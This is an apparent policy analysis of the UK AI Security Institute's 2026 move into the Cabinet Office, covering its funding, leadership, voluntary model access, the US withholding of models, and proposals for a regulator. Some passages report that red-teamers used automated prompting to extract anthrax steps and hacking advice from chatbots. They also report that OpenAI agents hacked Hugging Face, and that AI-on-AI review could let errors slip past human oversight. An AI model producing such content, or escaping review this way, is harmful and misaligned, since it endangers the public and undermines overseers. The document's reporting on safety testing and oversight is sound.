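The institute needed very little of this. It has no statutory powers, so there were none to transfer. The Investment Security Unit was a harder case, because the National Security and Investment Act gives its powers to the Secretary of State, and ministers had to be sure that its new department had a minister of that rank. DSIT held the institute's contracts, grant agreements and personal data, and a single order can transfer them all to a Cabinet Office minister. The institute's staff work for the Crown whichever department they are in, so the move did not end anyone's employment.

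Pay and hiring are more awkward to transfer. DSIT had agreed the large technical allowances that the institute relies on to recruit, and the Civil Service Commission had given DSIT, not the institute, permission to hire some specialists without open competition. The Cabinet Office presumably has to obtain or confirm both arrangements. The institute would have avoided this work if it had employed its own staff.

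### How far the transfer has gone

In July the government said that the institute "will move", but gave no date, staff numbers or budget. By September Cabinet Office ministers were clearly responsible for it. When the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, a Cabinet Office spokesperson answered for the government, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. Two weeks later the Cabinet Office announced changes to the institute's leadership. The institute's website still had a DSIT footer at the start of December. This is probably an oversight, but a strange one, because the institute asks companies to trust it with secrets and needs them to know who is accountable for those secrets.

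These announcements don't show that the money has moved. DSIT had asked MPs for the institute's 2026–27 funding as part of its own total. The Treasury normally adjusts departments' totals after a reorganisation in the Supplementary Estimates, which reach Parliament in about February, so MPs will probably not vote any of the institute's money to the Cabinet Office until early 2027. The Cabinet Office's permanent secretary will then answer to Parliament for it. The plan for £60 million a year until 2030 was DSIT's, and the fact sheet contains no commitment to it. Burnham's ministers have given no sign of wanting to cut the funding, but the Cabinet Office has its own savings to find and no particular reason to treat DSIT's plan as a promise.

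Parliament also has to rearrange its scrutiny, because the Commons usually has one select committee for each department. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, whose committee had covered DSIT, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, at both of his new departments. She asked whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough after OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, or whether the government was considering "additional statutory requirements" (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Liam Byrne's business committee was also pursuing the institute that week, and a third committee, on public administration, normally covers the Cabinet Office. Three committees might give the institute more scrutiny than it had under DSIT, or each might assume that another was doing the detailed work.

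### The reasons and the criticism

The government's general reason for abolishing DSIT was that technology and innovation "are not separate sectors of our economy" and belonged with the departments where they could do the most for growth. Jonathan Reynolds, the Business Secretary, said the change would bring technology closer to industrial policy, and Narayan promised to act "with pace" (Raconteur).

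This is a reasonable argument for putting research funding next to business support, but it has little to do with the institute, which promotes growth only by making people more willing to trust AI. The nearest thing to a reason for moving the institute is the fact sheet's phrase "to deliver this step change", which refers to the spread of AI through the civil service. In 2023 ministers had deliberately left that work with DSIT's policy teams, separate from the institute.

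A better reason for the move, which the government did not give, was that the institute's work on cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control arguably has more in common with the Cabinet Office's work than with DSIT's work on broadband and research grants. The Cabinet Office houses the officials who support the National Security Council and coordinate the response to emergencies.

Critics mostly objected to the abolition of DSIT, not to the institute's new home. Matt Clifford, who wrote the government's AI plan, called the decision "a big mistake" that would waste valuable time. He knew DSIT well, but he also still chaired ARIA, which was about to lose its sponsor department for the second time. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, warned that civil servants leave when faced with random reorganisations. His warning carries more weight because he had spent three years recruiting the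 sort of people he was talking about, and because the chair of a government body has little to gain from annoying a new Prime Minister. It also shows why an outside chair is useful, since the institute's staff could not have criticised the reorganisation in public.

The Institute for Government's research gives the critics some support. Raconteur cited its estimate that a new department costs at least £15 million upfront and far more in lost productivity. It also cited the finding that later governments broke up large merged departments, such as Edward Heath's Department of Trade and Industry, partly because big sectors crowded out small ones. But the research covers earlier reorganisations. Burnham mostly enlarged or renamed existing departments instead of building a new one, so the £15 million estimate may be too high here. Crowding out is more likely to affect science in the enlarged business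 department than the AI Security Institute, which was not part of that merger.

Some business leaders worried mainly about delay. Raconteur mentioned industry estimates, without naming a source, that the reorganisation could take up six months. Liz Kendall, the outgoing Technology Secretary, had said in January that Britain had two years to secure a foothold in AI. If the six-month figure is right, the disruption should end in late January 2027, shortly before MPs are likely to vote on moving the institute's money.

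There is little sign so far that the move has damaged the institute. According to the spokesperson LBC quoted, it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the model's public release at the start of September, about six weeks after the reorganisation. It took until September to confirm a meeting that Byrne's committee had requested in July, but the summer recess could explain the delay as easily as the move. The change of director began before Burnham took office, since the job advertisement was online in June.

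Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, stepped back from her full-time job at the end of September, after the move. The government attributed this to "personal circumstances". Nothing contradicts that explanation, so her decision is not good evidence for Hogarth's warning. A better test will come around April 2027, when the two-year appointments of some senior researchers end and the Cabinet Office has to persuade them to stay.

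### The people in charge

Narayan is now the minister closest to the institute. He had been AI minister at DSIT. Burnham promoted him to minister of state, the rank below Secretary of State, with the right to attend Cabinet. Burnham told the Commons in September that the promotion had "lifted the level of the conversation about artificial intelligence within Government" (LBC).

That may be true for AI policy as a whole, but the effect on the institute is less certain. The Technology Secretary had been a full member of the Cabinet with her own department. Narayan attends Cabinet but works for two departments, one of which exists to attract investment, including from the companies whose models the institute tests. The government's fund for investing in British AI firms is also split between these two departments. The institute's ministers had the same divided interests under DSIT, so the joint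 post makes an existing problem more visible.

Until September, Leung was both the Prime Minister's adviser on AI and the institute's chief technology officer. She had taken on the advisory role while the institute was still in DSIT, so a senior member of its staff already had direct access to the Prime Minister before the institute moved to his department. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) lists her new roles as vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the AI Taskforce. She also took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution.

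The dual appointment links the institute to the team that writes the government's AI strategy. It also means that the second most senior person on the institute's outside leadership advises a taskforce whose job includes finding opportunities for growth. If the institute had a statutory board, conflict-of-interest rules would probably cover this arrangement. Without one, the safeguard is mostly Leung's own judgement, though her taskforce title helps a little by limiting her to security.

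When the Cabinet Office announced her departure as the Prime Minister's adviser on AI, it did not name a successor, saying only that one would follow "in due course". Burnham had announced the taskforce, and the adviser role to support it, only two months earlier.

Two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, now run the institute day to day. In September Byrne had addressed a letter to de Zoete as the institute's director. By November both men had signed the institute's most important letter as directors.

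### The letter of 29 November

The letter went to Burnham on Sunday 29 November. He had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind the day before about the pace of progress, according to 10 Downing Street. On Monday 30 November he appeared before the Liaison Committee, the group of select committee chairs who question the Prime Minister a few times a year.

In the four-page letter, de Zoete and Burnikell were mainly concerned with AI companies using their own models to build the next ones. They thought progress could speed up markedly as early as 2027 if this continued, according to a summary by the business magazine Inc. Russia. At the extreme, AI systems might design better systems, which would then design better ones, with no people involved. This process, called recursive self-improvement, could compress years of change into much less time.

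They drew on three years of the institute's own research and on figures from the companies:

- In August 2026 Claude, Anthropic's model, led 26% of the company's AI research work under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. AI played a substantial part in more than 90% of the work.
- The average OpenAI researcher was directing agents that did the equivalent of almost six eight-hour days of work every day. At the start of the year it had been about half a day.
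- In September the agents' work, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, would have cost about twice as much as the researchers' pay, leaving out their shares.

The institute had also estimated that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete on its own was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut that estimate to under five months, and stronger models had since improved even faster, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

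The directors' most useful argument was that if AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can review, the companies will have to hand the reviewing to other AI systems. Any mistake those systems miss can carry over into the next generation of models. This could happen without full automation, with people still nominally in charge at every stage, so "humans in the loop" would be a weaker safeguard than it sounds.

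Secrecy made this worse, because companies were using their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, and might never release some of them. Governments could therefore learn what AI could do long after the companies did. The directors also warned that clear signs of self-improvement might appear only once it had begun, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, which relayed a report by Politico. An institute that mostly sees models shortly before their release is badly placed to notice such a change inside a company.

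de Zoete and Burnikell were careful about the limits of their evidence. Many of the figures came from the companies' own assessments, and Anthropic had not yet recorded any fully autonomous development. A shortage of computing power, a lack of new training data and AI's weakness at interpreting ambiguous results could all slow progress down. They did not know when the acceleration would come or how large it would be. For the near term, they promised draft voluntary standards on monitoring advanced models, being open about automated research and managing risk.

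Burnham put the case more strongly. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he read out the directors' statement that how far automation would go was "highly uncertain", then added in his own words that the prospect of self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". A Reuters report carried by The Straits Times attributed that phrase to the letter. The warning of a "dangerous tipping point" was also Burnham's. He may have been right on both points, and he did read out the directors' caveats. But the confusion shows how quickly a minister's version of official advice can replace the original, and readers can correct the error only because they have the letter.

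### What Burnham announced

At the hearing, Burnham set out four principles for an international agreement: human control over AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and the use of AI for good. He wanted the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027. That evening he followed up with a two-page letter to the committee, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (Burnham, 2026).

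He also created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. A Cabinet committee is a small group of ministers whose decisions bind the whole government. Through it, ministers from every relevant department could have to respond together to the institute's findings. But the committee is as fragile as the institute's own position, because a Prime Minister can create a Cabinet committee, change its members or abolish it without consulting Parliament, and many committees don't outlast the Prime Minister who set them up.

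The institute is also to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and Burnham offered its expertise to other countries and to companies that want independent evaluations, according to 10 Downing Street. Ministers founded the institute to test models, do research and share information. Writing standards for governments to discuss moves it towards policy, even though the standards are voluntary. Adding this work needed no more formality than Peter Kyle's change in February 2025, and few people are likely to object this time because it expands the institute's role.

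The institute may also get more money. 10 Downing Street said the Budget had provided another £500 million for testing advanced AI, using AI in cyber defence and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. That is more than twice the £240 million DSIT had planned for the institute over four years, but the government gave no breakdown, so the institute's share is unknown.

### What the letter says about frankness and control

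The directors wrote to Burnham without going through a Secretary of State and told him there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. That is an awkward conclusion to publish for a government that wants AI companies to invest in Britain.

Burnham seems to have been expecting the letter. He told the committee that he had taken "considerable advice" before speaking. The letter arrived the day before a hearing at which he announced a new committee, a set of principles and a role for the institute, none of which his staff could have prepared overnight. Downing Street issued its press release at 3.14pm on the Monday, and the letter appeared on GOV.UK ten minutes later. He or his office had probably discussed its contents with the directors beforehand, and may have asked for it.

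That doesn't make the advice less honest, because ministers often ask for a formal letter when they want to act on something they have already heard in private, and the directors kept their uncertainties in. But it limits what outsiders can learn from the episode. The Prime Minister wanted them to see this letter and chose the afternoon it came out, under his name on GOV.UK as well as on the institute's site. They can't tell whether the directors have written others, or what would have happened to a letter that criticised the government's plans for AI in the civil service, which the same department is now responsible for.

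The move probably made a modest difference to the institute's access to the Prime Minister. Hogarth had reported to Sunak from inside DSIT, and Leung had advised two Prime Ministers while working at the institute, one of them before it moved. How much a Prime Minister hears from the institute depends more on whether they want to than on which department it sits in.

### What an Act would have altered

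The institute has outlasted the department that created it and has operated under three Prime Ministers from two parties. Burnham told the committee that Sunak deserved credit for founding it and called it "a global asset" (Byrne). This praise from a Labour Prime Minister for a Conservative predecessor gives the institute more protection than most units have.

Surviving one move is weak evidence that the Institute will last. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation also changed departments in 2023 and kept working, but DSIT broke it up less than two years later. The American testing centre has survived too, but under a third name. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

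An Act would not have stopped Burnham from abolishing DSIT. If the institute had been a statutory corporation like ARIA, he could also have given it a new sponsor without asking Parliament, as he did with ARIA. Moving it to the Cabinet Office might have been slightly harder. An Act like ARIA's gives powers over the body to "the Secretary of State", and Cabinet Office ministers often do not hold that rank. Burnham would have needed one who did, or an Order in Council, which either House could have annulled, to transfer the powers. An Act could therefore have left the institute in a worse place, because the easy course would have been to let it follow ARIA to the business department, further from the Prime Minister and among the officials most concerned with investment.

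The institute's staff would have noticed the difference most, because with a separate employer they would have kept the same pay arrangements, hiring rules and contracts. Their chair would have had less reason to worry about people leaving. Companies that had lent the institute their models would have continued to deal with the same legal person. The reorganisation would have changed very little except which minister appointed the board and paid the grant.

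In the same July 2026 fact sheet, the UK government announced a new OneGov Delivery Agency, which will run civil service pensions, recruitment, security vetting and the government's cars "at arm's length" within the Cabinet Office family. Ministers were therefore willing to set up a new arm's-length body at the time, but they did not mention the two-year-old promise to put the institute at arm's length too.

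An Act would have made the most difference to the letter if it had included a right to publish, like the one the Food Standards Agency has. The directors could then have released their advice on the Sunday, before Burnham spoke. In November 2026 that would have made the advice public a day earlier, but under a Prime Minister who did not want the public to read it, the right to publish would decide whether anyone outside government saw it.

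## Testing models without legal powers

On 1 September 2026, six weeks after the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, Anthropic launched its model Mythos 5.1 without first letting the institute test it. No British law requires an AI company to show the government a model before releasing it.

### How voluntary access works

The institute has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers to evaluate their models, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). The agreements are voluntary, so each company decides which models to offer for testing. The institute's staff generally test these models through an interface while the models stay on the company's servers.

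*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, by a New York Times reporter in The Indian Express, describes four members of a red team, testers who attack a system as a malicious user would, asking a chatbot how to make anthrax. When it refused, they ran a program that sent it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually gave them a list of equipment and step-by-step instructions. The team passes such weaknesses to the company. Its leader, Xander Davies, said that companies try to fix them and report back. His team had recently needed about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot, and the institute had found major gaps in every leading model it had tested.

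The companies have good reasons to take part. Skilled attackers look for faults in their products at public expense, and some have worked in the intelligence agencies and know more about weapons than a company could easily find out. Cooperating also gives ministers less reason to regulate a company.

In return, a developer gives up very little control. It can withhold a model, offer it only a few days before launch, too late for anyone to act on the findings, or supply an early version that differs from the one it will sell. Even if the institute finds a dangerous fault, the company can release the model. The institute could then publish the finding or warn ministers, but a company that expected bad publicity might not offer its next model.

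Voluntary access worked best in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, the first model in the series, but withheld it from the public because it could find and exploit security flaws in computer networks. The institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement. Liz Kendall, then the Technology Secretary, told reporters that many other countries wanted to learn from its work. In August her former junior minister, Kanishka Narayan, called Britain's early access "really, really unique" and said only the United States had the same, according to ITPro's *Reports: UK could consider regulation*.

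### The interruption

By then the American government had begun to decide who could use the newest models. In early June Trump signed an executive order that promised a "voluntary process" for companies to share models with the government 30 days before a wide release. The order ruled out a "licensing regime", according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. In mid-June his administration put export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic withdrew both. A peer told the Lords on 16 June that Trump had given the company less than 90 minutes to act, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications* (2026). The institute had tested both models before their release, so the controls did not affect that work.

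On 25 June, Axios's *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the White House had asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to partners the government approved. Axios called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. OpenAI agreed, according to Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (CNN). By August the government was also approving the lists of organisations that got early access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's strongest models. The White House called this voluntary, but people familiar with the arrangement disagreed, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*.

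Anthropic then launched Mythos 5.1 and gave it only to approved partners. The Financial Times reported that the company had let American testers, but not the institute, examine the model before its release. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* described this as the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. British officials told the Financial Times they feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. Anthropic gave no explanation, so it is unclear whether the company or Washington made the decision.

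On 9 September Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, raised the report at Prime Minister's Questions. Burnham replied that AI posed risks to national security but could also help keep people safe (LBC).

Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, gave a fuller answer that month in a letter to Liam Byrne, the committee chair who had been pressing him for a meeting. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes him as writing that Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". He added that the institute spoke to Anthropic every day and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that he also wrote that the institute could test models that represented "industry-wide capability jumps".

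This is a reasonable defence, because rival models often have similar abilities and the institute can learn a good deal about one from another. But their safeguards can be quite different, so a tester who has seen only one model can't vouch for the other's. De Zoete's point that Anthropic had treated all foreigners alike is also less reassuring than it sounds, because Britain had been the exception in April.

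On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the President on cybersecurity, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them. A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to secure American systems first, and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model". This appears to conflict with the institute's testing of Astra a few weeks earlier, unless American officials had already finished reviewing Astra. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

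Politico's story came at an awkward time for Burnham, who had gone to the UN General Assembly in New York that week to present the institute as a leader in AI safety. He met Trump there on the Tuesday, and the story appeared on the Thursday.

Ministers spent the next few weeks trying to regain access. Narayan later said that they had worked with the US government and the companies in New York and at Dumfries House in Scotland, where the King had hosted AI company leaders (The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*). On 12 October, he announced in a speech at Imperial College London that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

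Narayan's example proves less than it seems to. Politico reported that the American request covered OpenAI and Anthropic but not Google. Narayan did not list the other models, so it is unclear whether they included Mythos 5.1. Ministers had also never confirmed that the institute had lost access to anything else, so it was hard to tell what access had been regained. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) wrote in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that access returned after 17 days. They seem to have counted from Politico's report. Narayan's speech came 41 days after the launch of Mythos 5.1.

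When a reporter asked how secure the access was, Narayan said that anyone relying on somebody else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express).

### Would a law have helped?

Cavanaugh and Camilleri pointed out that the institute cannot compel a company to share a model, and only legislation could change this. Parliament could, for example, require every developer to give the institute 30 days with a new model before offering it in Britain, and fine those that refused. Such a law would have some force because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices and paying customers there, so a British court could collect the fines.

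But the law would have been little use in September. Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to organisations in the United States, so it had no British sales of the model to lose. Parliament could write a wider law covering every model built by a company that did some business in Britain, wherever the model was sold. Under that law, Anthropic would have had to choose between a British fine and a quarrel with the government of the United States, where it has its headquarters and most of its staff. It would probably have paid the fine or left Britain.

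A British law would help more against an American request than against an American order. A company can decline a request, and would find that easier if it could tell the White House that British law required it to. Once Washington issues a binding order, as it did in June, the company can't obey both governments and will almost certainly obey its own. The administration seems to have needed less than 90 minutes to enforce the June order, so it could quickly turn a request into an order if a company cited British law.

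Ministers' strongest threat would be to shut a company out of the British market, but this would also hurt British customers. Companies and public bodies use these models every day, and the government has signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to explore using them in public services. Developers know this, so they might well doubt that ministers would carry out the threat. Britain has about 70 million people and the EU about 450 million, so a company could also give up the British market more easily than the European one.

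Diplomacy had better results in 2026. Ministers could offer Washington things that a market regulator could not, including an intelligence partnership and help from a testing body with several times the budget of the American centre. They also had Britain's upcoming G20 presidency and an invitation from the King. Within weeks the minister announced that testing was under way. A fine or court order would have taken longer, because a company can appeal against either for years.

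The institute's closeness to ministers helped a little, since nobody had to work out who spoke for it. But ministers could have negotiated just as well for a statutory corporation, as they do for British companies that face foreign tariffs.

Diplomacy has drawbacks that are harder to see. The government hasn't disclosed what it agreed with Washington, or whether American officials still review each model first. A minister who has just asked the White House for a favour is also in a poor position to introduce a law it would dislike. In the week of the dispute, Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme".

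On the evidence of 2026, diplomacy was the better tool when the American government was the obstacle. It is much weaker against a company that refuses access for its own reasons, perhaps because it disliked the institute's last findings or wants to launch before a rival. The White House would have little reason to intervene, and British ministers could only ask. A power to demand access would help most in such cases. It might also help in a dispute with Washington, because American companies that needed a British test before selling in Britain would have a commercial reason to lobby their own government to allow the test.

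Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggested instead that the institute depend less on early access. They wanted it to help build up the private firms that check AI systems, using Inspect, the institute's own free testing software, which other countries' institutes already use. The UK Accreditation Service could then certify firms that met standards the institute had helped to set. They also wanted the institute to research ways of verifying AI systems and tracing what AI agents do, perhaps with ARIA. They accepted that the work with private firms would need a political decision to widen the institute's remit, and warned against overstretching its technical staff. No foreign government could stop this work, though ministers would not learn from it what an unreleased model can do.

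### The EU AI Office

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission the powers the institute lacks, and the Commission entrusts the work to its AI Office. The Office, set up in 2024 inside the Commission's digital department, has no legal existence of its own, so it is the closest EU equivalent to a directorate. Britain's Investment Security Unit similarly works for a minister who holds the legal powers.

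The Office can demand documents and information from any company that sells a general-purpose model in the EU. It can also test the model, or appoint outside experts to do so, if the answers don't settle whether the company is obeying the law or if the model might pose a serious risk across the EU. The company must then provide access, which can include the source code. The Commission can require a company to reduce a risk, and can restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the market. If a company intentionally or negligently fails to provide information or access, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice.

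These enforcement powers took effect only in August 2026, so there is little experience to judge them by. The voluntary system gave Britain access to Mythos in April, when no EU body had access for safety testing. TNO, a Dutch research organisation, noted at the time that nobody could independently verify Anthropic's claims about the model because it was not public.

Even now, the Office would have struggled to get access to Mythos 5.1. The AI Act's duties apply mainly to models that a company puts on the EU market, and Anthropic was not selling this one in Europe. The Act also does not give the Office a right to test every model before release. Its powers are for checking whether companies obey the rules, whereas the institute wants to examine upcoming models early.

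The Office is still a useful comparison because it has strong powers but no independence from the Commission, to which it belongs. The Commission both promotes investment in AI and polices it, so it has the same divided interests as British ministers. The right to appeal protects companies from biased decisions, and they would have the same protection in Britain if Parliament gave powers to a minister and the institute did the testing.

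### The two committees' plans

Two parliamentary committees proposed more independent arrangements that autumn. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party group of MPs and peers, reported on 14 September, ten days before the Politico story. It was mainly concerned about discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge AI-assisted decisions. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, the committee argued that British law puts most of the responsibility on organisations that use AI rather than on those that design it. It added that regulators cannot test a system before release or stop its release, and that the institute has no statutory power.

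The Joint Committee on Human Rights wanted Parliament to create a single independent oversight body. According to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, the body would take complaints, set codes of practice, require companies to be open about their systems and impose sanctions on those that broke the rules. Riskier systems would carry heavier duties, and some uses, such as subliminal manipulation, would be illegal. Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* reports that the committee also wanted to prohibit the development of superintelligence, with the details left to a public consultation. The Information Commissioner's Office was less alarmed, and told the committee that AI's challenges to privacy were not "insurmountable under the current legislation".

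In November, Byrne's committee, by then called the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, published *Guardrails for Growth*, which dealt more directly with the institute's position. According to a summary by SCL, a society for technology lawyers, the report found ten weaknesses in Britain's safeguards, including the lack of any legal power to get access to models. Developers had assured the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but the evidence showed that each company set its own safety threshold and judged for itself whether it had met it.

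The committee called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament and a new regulator separate from the institute. The institute would give ministers technical evidence, ministers would decide how much risk the country should accept, and the regulator would enforce that decision. Kyle's abandoned plan would have given the institute itself a statute.

| Body | Position | What it covers | Main powers |
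|---|---|---|---|
| The institute | Part of the Cabinet Office | The most advanced models | None |
| EU AI Office | Part of the European Commission | General-purpose models on the EU market | Demand information and access; fines, restrictions and withdrawals through the Commission |
| Human rights committee's oversight body | Independent, created by an Act | AI across the whole supply chain | Codes of practice, transparency rules, sanctions |
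| *Guardrails for Growth* regulator | Separate from the institute, created by an Act | High-risk systems that the law designates | Require independent checks, pause training and testing, delay or ban a release, suspend a service |

The body proposed by the human rights committee would spend much of its time on ordinary uses of AI, such as a landlord's or employer's screening software, where testing what the newest models can do is not much help. The regulator proposed in *Guardrails* would mostly deal with the same few companies as the institute.

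### For and against a separate regulator

The best reason to keep testing apart from punishment is that companies trust a technical adviser more than an enforcer, as the Tony Blair Institute argued in 2024. At present a company can let Davies's team test an unfinished model with known faults, because the result is a list of repairs. If the same team could recommend a fine, the company's lawyers would want to approve every conversation, and the company might offer only what the law required. British air safety separates the two roles in the same way. Accident investigators find out what went wrong and a separate body, the Civil Aviation Authority, enforces the rules, so pilots and airlines can talk more freely to the investigators.

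Testers can measure how much a model helps somebody make a nerve agent, but they can't work out from the measurement how much help is too much. That depends on what the public would lose without the model and how much risk people will accept. The argument for leaving that choice to ministers is that MPs can question them and voters can remove their government, whereas the institute's staff are unelected. The committee also wanted firms and the public to know the evidence behind a limit and how to challenge it, which is easier when the people who produce the evidence don't also enforce the limit.

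There are good objections to a separate regulator. The most practical is that it would be looking for the same technical staff as the institute, which needed three years, special hiring rules and large pay allowances to recruit about a hundred. A signatory of an open letter that called for a ban on superintelligence argued in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) that the institute should become the regulator because it already had the expertise. The committee's plan partly avoids the staffing problem, because its regulator could make companies pay for independent checks instead of doing its own. But an assessor who depends on a developer for fees has a reason to be lenient, as the history of company auditing suggests.

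Testing is also hard to keep separate from regulation in practice. Suppose a company voluntarily lets the institute test a model, and the testers find it can help attack a power grid. If they tell the regulator, the next company will be more careful about what it shows them. If the law forbids them to tell, the regulator might let a dangerous model through while the institute's staff know about the danger. Parliament could require the institute to report only the most serious findings, which is probably the best compromise, but companies would worry most about those findings.

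OpenAI's recent position weakens the claim that companies would stop cooperating with a tester that had legal powers. In September it called for mandatory national safety rules for the biggest AI companies, including independent assessments, according to TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK*. TechRadar pointed out that expensive rules can help rich companies, because smaller competitors struggle to pay for compliance. A company that wants rules for that reason may still resist a particular test, but OpenAI would find it hard to object publicly to an assessor whose powers it had asked governments to create.

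A separate regulator could stop a company from launching a model in Britain, but it could pause "high-risk training" only in Britain, and most frontier training happens in the United States. Byrne's committee recognised that Britain needs cooperation from other countries. It asked ministers to publish, within three months, their objectives for the G20 presidency, including cooperation on access to models, but did not want safeguards at home to wait for an international agreement.

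### What ministers have done

Ministers have not ruled out legislation, but they have not committed to it. In August Narayan said he would consider a law requiring testing before release if that became the right way to protect the public, but did not want to obsess over "the mechanism". In his October speech he promised to legislate "wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute replied that the speech contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. She added that even the reporting of AI incidents, the most modest idea in the speech, might apply only to the organisations that suffer them, not the companies whose models cause them.

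The bill most likely to become law is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was in the Lords in October. It would tighten security rules for services such as health, energy and water, extend those rules to data centres and require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. On 30 November, Downing Street said the government would pass the bill and add a commitment to review whether the rules should also cover government services. The bill would help victims of an AI-assisted attack respond, but Downing Street did not mention any power to test a model beforehand.

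Some peers proposed using the bill to let a Secretary of State order, as a last resort, the shutdown of a data centre or AI system that threatened lives or critical services. The Cabinet Office rejected this, telling the BBC that Britain could not "simply turn AI off", because blocking access at home would not stop people from developing or misusing a system elsewhere (Mondaq (2026)). That is true, but it is a weak objection to a power meant for emergencies inside Britain, where the government would still want to protect a hospital from a system running in a domestic data centre.

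Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who chairs the human rights committee, introduced a much more drastic measure in September. His Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the campaign group ControlAI drafted, would ban AI systems capable of overpowering the authorities and causing serious damage to national security, and would restrict the resources needed to build them. It is a private member's bill, and few of those become law without the government's help.

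Burnham did not announce a regulator when he set out his plans for AI on 30 November, and left independent checks on developers to the agreement he wanted from the G20. The government normally replies to a select committee within two months, so its response to *Guardrails for Growth* is due around January 2027. If ministers accepted the committee's plan and introduced a bill in mid-2027, and if passing the bill and setting up the regulator took as long as they did for ARIA, the regulator would open in the first half of 2029.
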